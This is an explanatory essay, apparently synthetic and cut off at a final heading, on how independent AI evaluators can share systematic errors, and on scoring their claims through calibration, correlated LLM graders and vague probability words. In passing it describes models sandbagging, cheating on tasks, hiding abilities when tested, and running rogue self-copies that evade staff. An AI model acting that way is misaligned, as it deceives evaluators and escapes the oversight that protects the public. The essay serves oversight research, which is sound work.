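# Can an independent AI evaluator still be systematically miscalibrated? How evaluators could measure and correct their own judgment

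## What AI evaluators claim, and what independence protects

AI evaluators are organizations that test AI systems and judge how capable and how dangerous they are. Developers run many such tests on their own models. A third-party evaluator is an outside organization that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims, and a safety institute is a government body that evaluates AI systems. Outside evaluators are useful because a company has reasons to judge its own models leniently. But an evaluator under no pressure from a company may still rate AI systems as safer or more dangerous than they are, and do so for years without noticing.

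METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organization at the end of 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR lists fifteen evaluations since March 2023. It carried out twelve in partnership with a developer. The other three, all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

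The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government. *Our 2025 year in review*, by its director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that the institute has tested more than 30 models, with test suites for hacking, chemistry and biology, and alignment, which is roughly whether a model does what its makers intend. The institute also looks for sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. It depends on developers' cooperation, and the government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with it. The international network of such institutes, NAAIMES (2026), has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States.

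### Four kinds of claim

Evaluators publish statements of very different kinds, often in the same document.

Some of the claims AI evaluators make are measurements. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This means the model would complete half the time a task that takes a skilled human 162 minutes. A measurement also depends on the evaluator's choices, and the range may not reflect their effect. When METR (2026) tested the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, where the model passed a task in a way its designers had not meant to allow. Counting those runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures.

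Evaluators also report searches that found nothing. In August 2026, after an initial scan, METR (2026) wrote that it had no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the scan was to detect such hacking if it had occurred, which readers cannot determine from the statement alone.

Evaluators also judge risk. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The evaluators used their own judgment, not a formula, to draw this conclusion from measurements, company information, red-team exercises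 and published literature.

In the same document, METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months". This forecast can be checked later if someone first defines "substantially".

Evaluators' claims range from measured time horizons to forecasts, and those closer to forecasts rely more on human judgment and carry fewer of the usual signs of precision. Presenting different kinds of claims together can hide this. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave the time horizon in minutes and, in the same sentence, called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. A reader may easily take the risk verdict to be more precise than it is because it appears beside an exact number.

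### Calibration, discrimination, bias and noise

An invented example shows how such judgments go wrong. Three evaluators each examine the same twenty models and estimate the probability that each model can break into a practice computer network without human help. All three rate the same ten models as more likely to succeed. A year later, fuller tests establish which models can break in.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Average | Models that had the ability |
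|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten likelier models | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50% | 8 of 10 |
| Ten less likely models | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 3 of 10 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. Evaluator B gave each of ten models a 50% chance of having the ability, and eight had it, so B's calibration is poor. A well-calibrated evaluator would have said about 80%.

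Discrimination is how well a judge gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't, whatever the exact numbers. The three did fairly well on this, since the ability turned up in 80% of the models they rated higher and in 30% of the rest. A judge can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Someone who answered 55% for every model would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole set, because eleven of the twenty had the ability, but would not have discriminated between the models at all.

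Noise is scatter that differs from judge to judge. Evaluator A is five points below B, and C is five points above, so averaging the three cancels the noise. Shared bias is an error that every member of a group makes in the same direction. Averaging doesn't remove it, so the average for the more likely models is still 30 points too low.

Judge *i*'s stated probability can be written as *q + b + eᵢ*, where *q* is the true frequency, *b* is the bias all judges share and *eᵢ* is that judge's own deviation. If the deviations are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* judges has an expected squared error of *b² + σ²/n*. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If σ is five percentage points, averaging a hundred evaluators would reduce the noise to half a point but leave a 30-point shared bias unchanged.

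The evaluators can discover their noise by comparing their answers with each other, but a shared bias shows up only when someone compares those answers with what the models could really do. Until then, the fact that their answers are all within ten points of each other may even look like confirmation.

### What each safeguard is for

The case for outside evaluation starts with the conflict of interest companies have when they assess themselves. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarizes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected to companies writing their own tests and grading themselves. Moving the test outside the company helps only if the company cannot influence the result by other means, and it has at least three: money, information and control over publication.

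Independent funding addresses an evaluator's wish to please whoever pays. Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small organizations, which makes them vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Without lying, a dependent evaluator may drop an awkward line of inquiry or settle a close call in the client's favour, and each choice can look reasonable on its own.

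Access guards against a different distortion, in which an evaluator reports honestly but the company has limited what it could examine. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at UK AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on the company's word. Poor access can also cause false alarms if an evaluator tests a version without the protections that users will have, but a missed danger is the more obvious worry.

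The right to publish prevents a company from releasing only the favorable findings. METR lacked that right for some of its best-known evaluations. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no power to approve its publication, but each could withdraw silently before clearing its private information for use. This option can skew the public record even if everything published is accurate, because companies with the most damaging information have the strongest reason to withdraw.

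Evaluators have begun to write these conditions down. The AEF-1 standard covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A common standard makes it harder for a developer to choose whichever evaluator demands the least. But all three areas concern the relationship between evaluator and developer, so an evaluator could meet the standard in full and still use a poor test.

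### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two developers went beyond occasional testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the material would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It asks that evaluators have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate for Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

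Anthropic supplied METR's six-member team with equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. Anthropic can require the redaction of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, a point central to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used that right almost at once in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

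OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four assessors: METR, the evaluator Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and can ask an assessor to delay publication.

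On paper, these terms are clearly better than those of June 2026, when OpenAI still had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. But both arrangements depend on the developers' consent.

### The dispute over METR

A month before Anthropic's announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators. He named METR as an example and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The newsletter writer SE Gyges attacked the comparison within days. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered flatly that it is not.

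The argument Gyges considers most serious is about personal ties. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges argues that METR probably would too by that standard.

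METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models. Gyges values these in the millions of dollars. Gyges also links METR through grants to Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient once supported the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, and later funded a RAND Corporation program that gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant this money for METR but admits to having no proof.

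Gyges's remaining objections are about capacity and power. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, compared with a company of thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access when it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel its supervisor.

METR says it manages conflicts of interest and discloses those it cannot remove. It calls the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments its highest priority. It relies on donations, takes no payment for its evaluations, and cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It discloses the free tokens and lists UK AISI among its donors. It has also denied in the past that it was an auditor or provided meaningful oversight, so it is up to Amodei to defend the banking comparison. Having access to Anthropic has not kept METR from criticizing the company. METR (2026) publicly found that part of an Anthropic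 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The best evidence that relationships affect METR's work comes from METR itself. In the notes to the Frontier Risk Report, it wrote that its need for good working relations with companies had influenced the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and had led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also held back some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission that these relationships influenced what it published is stronger evidence than any inference from shared offices.

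Gyges's facts establish that METR has an incentive to be lenient, but not that its judgments are too lenient. Other critics worry about a different allegiance. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators, including individuals at METR, have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. That tie, if it has any effect, probably makes evaluators more alarmed. Nobody can tell from a list of friendships and grants which influence is stronger, or whether either affects the verdicts at all. That would require comparing the verdicts with what happened.

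### Error without pressure

Suppose METR met all of Gyges's objections by moving out of Constellation, paying for its tokens, hiring nobody with a friend at a lab and gaining a legal right to stay inside Anthropic. Its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would still depend on how it treated cheating. If the rule it chose made models look weaker than they are, it would underestimate every model that cheated.

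A second independent evaluator might not catch the error either. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says outside assessments protect against blind spots, but they can do so only where the outsiders' blind spots differ from the company's and from one another's. Evaluators have good reasons to use similar methods. UK AISI expects the international network's first guidance on best practice to make evaluations easier to compare, and it probably will, but every institute that adopts the agreed method would also adopt any flaw in it. The methods are also new. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who was on METR's staff but writing in a personal capacity, says there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control.

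So an evaluator free of all pressure can still be wrong in a consistent direction, as the three invented evaluators were. Their error did not depend on anyone paying, misleading or censoring them. Even if each had an endowment, full access and the right to publish everything, their average for the likelier models would still be 50% when the answer is 80%.

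## How independent evaluators come to share an error

The three invented evaluators all made the same 30-point mistake about the likelier models. Real evaluators will rarely share an error so exactly. More often they will share part of it and differ in the rest, so extra opinions help, but less than their number suggests.

### Counting independent opinions

Evaluator *i*'s estimate is again *q + b + eᵢ* (truth, shared bias and noise), and averaging *n* estimates reduces only the noise, whose variance falls from σ² to σ²/*n*. Suppose now that *b* varies from one AI model to the next, with a mean of zero and a variance of τ², so that the evaluators jointly overrate some models and underrate others. The errors of any two evaluators then correlate at

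*r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)*

which is the share of each evaluator's error variance that all of them have in common. The error of their average has a variance of τ² + σ²/*n*. Averaging *m* fully independent evaluators of the same quality would give a variance of (τ² + σ²)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which describes the resulting upper bounds as "remarkably low". Five evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones. As the number of evaluators *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent evaluators *m* approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of evaluators can count as more than two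 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

Even these counts are optimistic, because they assume that the shared error averages out to zero over many models. If evaluators share a constant bias across all models, the correlation does not reflect it, and it adds to whatever error the table implies.

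Correlations well above 0.5 are common among human experts. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its page sales from the same five facts, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Correlations between experts' opinions, rather than their errors, overstate how much error they share, because competent experts also agree when they are right.

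Broomell and Budescu model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of pieces of evidence, plus random error. In their model, if two experts make no random errors and each looks at a different piece of evidence, their opinions correlate exactly as strongly as the two pieces do. So two AI evaluators gain little independence by using different tests if the same factors push both test scores up or down.

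### Three clean reports

Shared errors do similar damage when evaluators give yes-or-no answers. Suppose one AI system in ten has a certain dangerous flaw. A test detects the flaw in 75% of the systems that have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the systems that don't. Three evaluators test the same system, and all report that it is clean.

Suppose there are 10,000 such systems, of which 1,000 have the flaw. One test clears 250 of the flawed systems and 8,550 of the sound ones, so a system with one clean report still has a 2.8% chance of being flawed. If three tests err independently, only about 16 flawed systems pass all three, along with about 7,716 sound ones, and the chance falls to 0.2%. If the three tests err identically, the second and third reports add no information and the chance stays at 2.8%. A reader who sees only three clean reports can't tell which case applies.

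Errors that only partly overlap can do most of this harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flawed systems have a form of the flaw that no test of this kind can detect, and each test independently misses one in six of the other 900. Each test's sensitivity is still 75%, but about 104 flawed systems now pass all three. The chance of a flaw after three clean reports is 1.3%, more than six times what it would be if all their misses were independent.

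All of this arithmetic assumes a known sensitivity, which evaluators can learn only by testing themselves on cases where someone else knows the answer.

### The physical constants

Physics has one of the best records of separate experts being wrong together, because later measurements became precise enough to check the earlier ones. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002, first published in 1986) compared old published values with much better modern ones and found that the old error bars were too narrow. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside a range that should have excluded only 2%. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%.

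Each laboratory could make its error bars too narrow on its own. Cases where laboratories also agreed with each other are more troubling. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements, all made before 1973, of how far certain particles depart from a symmetry of nature. The six agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differ from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains the gap.

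The speed of light is a better-documented case. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, traces how its measured value settled about 17 kilometers per second too low between 1935 and 1941 and stayed there until after World War II.

| Source | Value (km/s) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | Rotating mirror |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | Modulated light |
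| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | Modulated light |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | Modulated light |
| Birge, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | Review of earlier results |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | Radar |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | Modulated light |

Raymond Birge, the physicist who recommended the 1942 value, treated the agreement between methods as evidence for it. In 1957, he noticed that the agreement had been too good. Eight results from six investigators using four methods agreed about twice as closely as their error bars implied. Independent errors would have scattered the results more widely.

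Birge explained that a precise experiment at first gives results far from the accepted value because of faults in the equipment, and the investigator looks for these faults until the result comes close to that value. "Then he stops!", Birge wrote. Investigators can come to share an error this way without copying each other or even intending to agree, because each one corrects the errors that lead away from the consensus but leaves in place those that lead towards it.

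Birge had helped narrow the error bars. According to Isaac, he divided the 1935 data into good and bad observations and took the uncertainty of ±6 from the good ones. With the full data, the uncertainty would have been ±13.3, and today's value would be only 1.3 standard deviations away.

The correction came partly from people who needed the speed of light for other work. British engineers who guided aircraft by radar during the Second World War found that the official value gave them systematic errors in distance. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting an American radar system for surveying, found that radar distances disagreed with distances measured on the ground, and he eventually traced the discrepancy to the official value. They could catch the error because they could check the value against something other than another laboratory's result.

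Later research confirms that error bars are too narrow for more than a few famous constants. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. If the stated uncertainties were right and followed the usual bell curve, fewer than one in a million pairs of results would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. In the comparisons between laboratories, 12% of pairs differed by that much. Experience does not necessarily fix the problem. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) found that successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime became more accurate, but their errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainties.

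The laboratories in those comparisons did not know the expected value or each other's results, so they had no incentive to agree. Their large disagreements at least gave them a reason to look for a fault. The six laboratories before 1973 had no such warning, and AI evaluators that share an error wouldn't have one either.

### Common tasks and threat models

According to the decision theorist Robert Winkler, whom Broomell and Budescu quote, experts' judgments correlate because experts have similar training and experience, see the same data and use similar aids. All three reasons apply to AI evaluators to some degree.

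An evaluator chooses its tasks based on a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm and which abilities it would need. Suppose every evaluator assumed that an AI agent could do lasting damage only by copying itself to an outside computer. They would all test for copying, and an agent able to do the damage from inside its developer's own network could pass every test. The evaluators would miss this danger even if they wrote their tasks separately and ran them honestly.

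Evaluators can also share an error because they use the same tasks. If the answers to a common set of tasks leaked into a model's training data, every evaluator who used the set would overrate that model. If some of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, every evaluator would underrate every model. Repeating the test at a second institute would not reveal either problem, because it would use the same tasks with different staff and computers. Bailey points out that in physics, a consistency check can miss even a large error if the conditions that the experimenters change have no effect on it.

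Bailey's example is a particle collider near a railway. For its first five years, nobody considered the trains when measuring the mass of one particle. Better monitoring then showed unexpected variations in the accelerator's magnetic field, and a long investigation found that current was leaking from the electric rail line through the machine. The same disturbance would have affected any additional measurements at that collider.

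A flaw in a shared task set or threat model would affect every evaluator who uses it. But today's tasks may not contain a serious flaw, and evaluators may not share enough tasks for their verdicts to go wrong together. Shared errors of this kind are plausible, and the international network's plan for common guidance could make them more likely, but the argument rests on reasoning, not on a measured correlation between evaluators.

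### Common elicitation methods

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators write instructions, provide tools, and decide how much time and computing power to allow. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and hardly ever more capable, so evaluators who share no methods could still err in the same direction. The effective number of opinions does not account for this constant bias.

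Shared methods would make the errors more alike in size as well. If several evaluators used the same software to turn a language model into an agent, a limitation in that software would hold the model back by a similar amount in each test. A shared rule for handling runs in which a model cheats would also make the errors more alike. The model itself may also cause a shared error, since one that hides its abilities whenever it recognizes a test would probably hide them from several evaluators, whatever their methods.

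Elicitation also has no natural stopping point, which makes it vulnerable to the habit Birge described. If a new model scores far below the published trend, an evaluator will probably suspect a broken tool or a poor prompt and keep working, but there is less reason to check a score that matches the trend. Each new result would then appear to confirm the trend, even though the trend influenced when the evaluator stopped. Deciding in advance how much effort to put into elicitation would reduce this influence.

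The error is almost certainly an underestimate, since a model can't show more ability than it has unless it cheats, has seen the answers or gets lucky. The size of the error and its similarity across evaluators depend on how hard each evaluator tries to draw out the model's ability and how much it borrows from other evaluators, so neither can be worked out from principle alone.

### Staff from one research community

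People who learned a subject in the same places may find the same arguments convincing. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety field forms its beliefs. They argue that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, risks to human survival and longtermism (the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight) have merged into a single "epistemic community". They use this term for a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge.

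"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" identifies four activities that hold the AI safety community together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student may read the community's books, take career advice from its organizations, then join an AI company and keep reading its forums. Members also work in universities and policy organizations. Someone at a company, someone at a nonprofit evaluator and a government adviser may therefore have different employers but much the same intellectual background.

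This resembles the shared training that makes experts' judgments correlate in other fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. Academic journals and rival departments are slow and often petty, but they expose an argument to people who have no sympathy with it.

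Ahmed and colleagues provide evidence that the community exists and has spread across institutions, but they do not measure whether its members make the same mistakes about AI systems. Members can also disagree fiercely, and not every evaluator belongs to the community. Accenture, for instance, is a general consultancy. The direction of any shared error is also unclear. A community that formed around the dangers of AI might read ambiguous results as alarming, whereas weak elicitation makes models look less capable. These errors could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size, because their causes are unrelated.

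Reviewers with different blind spots might come from what is often called the AI ethics community, researchers and advocates who concentrate on harms that AI already causes. Ahmed and colleagues note that people often present this community as directly opposed to the AI safety community. Its reviewers would also share a background, but the resulting errors would probably overlap less with those of the people they were reviewing.

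### The same models as graders

The strongest evidence of shared error concerns the AI models that grade other models' answers. Many tests produce far more free-form answers than people can read, so using a language model to judge them has become standard. Two evaluators with separate staff and tasks may still depend on the same grader, or on two graders that make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong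 answers are more tempting than others to any reader, human or machine. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

The researchers then used one model's answers to grade the other models' answers. Each judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It also gave too little credit to models stronger than itself, because it could not recognize a right answer to a question it had got wrong. This second error matters more when evaluating the newest systems, since the grader may be older and weaker than the model under test. A reliable answer key avoids this problem, but many open-ended tasks don't have one.

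Replacing the grader with another company's model may not help much. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One judge, the largest of three related Qwen models, marked 71% of answers from a small model in the same family as correct, compared with 67% of answers from a Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable.

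In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for effective opinions to nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges counted as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not have raised that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy.

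The obvious remedies failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from rival companies, yet their errors were the most closely correlated of any pair, at 0.60, so together they count as 1.25 independent judges. Choosing the best model from each developer slightly lowered the effective number of independent judges, to 1.9, and asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it. Weighting the judges by their past accuracy barely helped, because the weights could not add information that none of the judges had. A panel of ten human annotators did better, counting as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, although that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

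Some of the apparent error may be honest disagreement, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. To check this, Kohli looked only at items on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and found that the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

A different kind of AI judge may still repeat the old judge's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, on scoring work against written criteria. The errors correlated across the two types. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors and, like it, gave lower marks than the human raters. Possible causes include overly literal reading, similar training and a reluctance to award top marks, but the data could not separate them.

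These experiments are strong evidence that AI graders share errors, but weaker evidence of how much those errors affect evaluators' verdicts. Judging sentences and multiple-choice answers is quite different from judging the long record of an agent's work, and the models that Kim, Goel and Kohli tested are now a year or more old. Evaluators can also reduce the effect of shared errors by using tasks that a computer can check exactly, or by having people regrade a sample.

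Kohli recommends calculating the effective number for every panel of AI judges and treating results with caution when it is less than half the actual number of judges. Evaluators could run the same calculation on one another. But it requires a list of each judge's errors, so someone must first establish the right answers, and the judges must have made claims specific enough to be marked right or wrong.

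## Writing findings as claims that can be scored

Two fair-minded people could agree about everything AI agents had done and still disagree about whether METR's forecast about rogue deployments came true. They might differ over what makes a deployment robust or when "the coming months" end.

An evaluator can avoid this by settling five things in advance: the event, the deadline, the probability, the rule for deciding whether the claim came true, and who will apply it. To take an invented example, METR could have given a 40% chance that, by the end of 2026, an AI agent in a security exercise at one of the four companies would keep an unauthorized copy of itself running for 72 hours while staff searched for it. Under the rule, an exercise would not count if staff had given the agent a password, and the claim would be void if no company held such an exercise. An outsider with access to the logs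 would apply the rule.

A warning with no deadline can never be proved wrong, because the harm may still be on its way. If a warning doesn't include a probability, an evaluator who was almost sure gets the same credit as one who thought the event only slightly more likely than not. Evaluators who apply their own rules may also read them generously without noticing.

Evaluators need a batch of claims, not just one, to detect poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated judge will be wrong about some claims it makes with 70% confidence.

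### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published two reports in 2026 on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe, and METR reviewed parts of both. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR accepted this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

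Much of the dispute was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. It had found in earlier research that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In its wider argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

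METR could hold both views because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. By the time it wrote, METR had evidence that was not in Anthropic's report. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any of them. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

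METR reasoned similarly in March, when it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

Waiting for such evidence makes a verdict safer but less useful, because the model is already in use. It also makes the evaluator harder to score. If METR turns out to be right about Opus 4.6, that might reflect good judgment of Anthropic's argument or just the lack of incidents in the weeks after release. If the evaluator recorded one probability based on the report alone and another based on all the evidence, a scorekeeper could distinguish the two.

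METR was less sure about the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

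METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

So METR accepted the main conclusion every time, but its reservations varied a good deal. A reader can tell that it was less confident in October than in March, but not by how much. "Best guess" could mean 55% or 90%, and "plausible" could mean 10% or 60%.

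### How readers understand "low" and "likely"

Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA's national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, described the same problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

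Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed meaning. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" 30%, give or take 10. Some colleagues resisted, but American intelligence agencies eventually adopted scales of this kind. Analysts don't always use them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, point to the agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 American election. It came with a scale of fourteen terms, but the key judgments used none of them. Instead, the CIA and FBI expressed "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency expressed "moderate confidence".

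Strictly, confidence is different from probability. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But readers and analysts often treat confidence and probability as the same thing.

Readers may not follow a published scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities the panel's sentences conveyed, and many gave much lower figures for "very likely", even with the panel's definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers next to the words in each sentence brought answers closer to those definitions.

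Misunderstandings of this kind can affect major decisions. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean the odds were good.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains many phrases that readers could interpret differently. In one of its main claims, Anthropic judges models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. On the current American intelligence scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 20% to 45%. Anthropic presumably means something much lower, but an intelligence official could easily misread it.

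The ambiguity grows when an argument combines several such claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations, and "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm from such misalignment would be mitigated. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, which gives a 0.2% chance that the misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated. Another might take them to mean 10% and 60%, which gives 4%, twenty times as much.

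Changes in a rating are just as hard to interpret. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" but added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". An outsider can't tell whether the company thought the risk had doubled, grown tenfold or hardly changed.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

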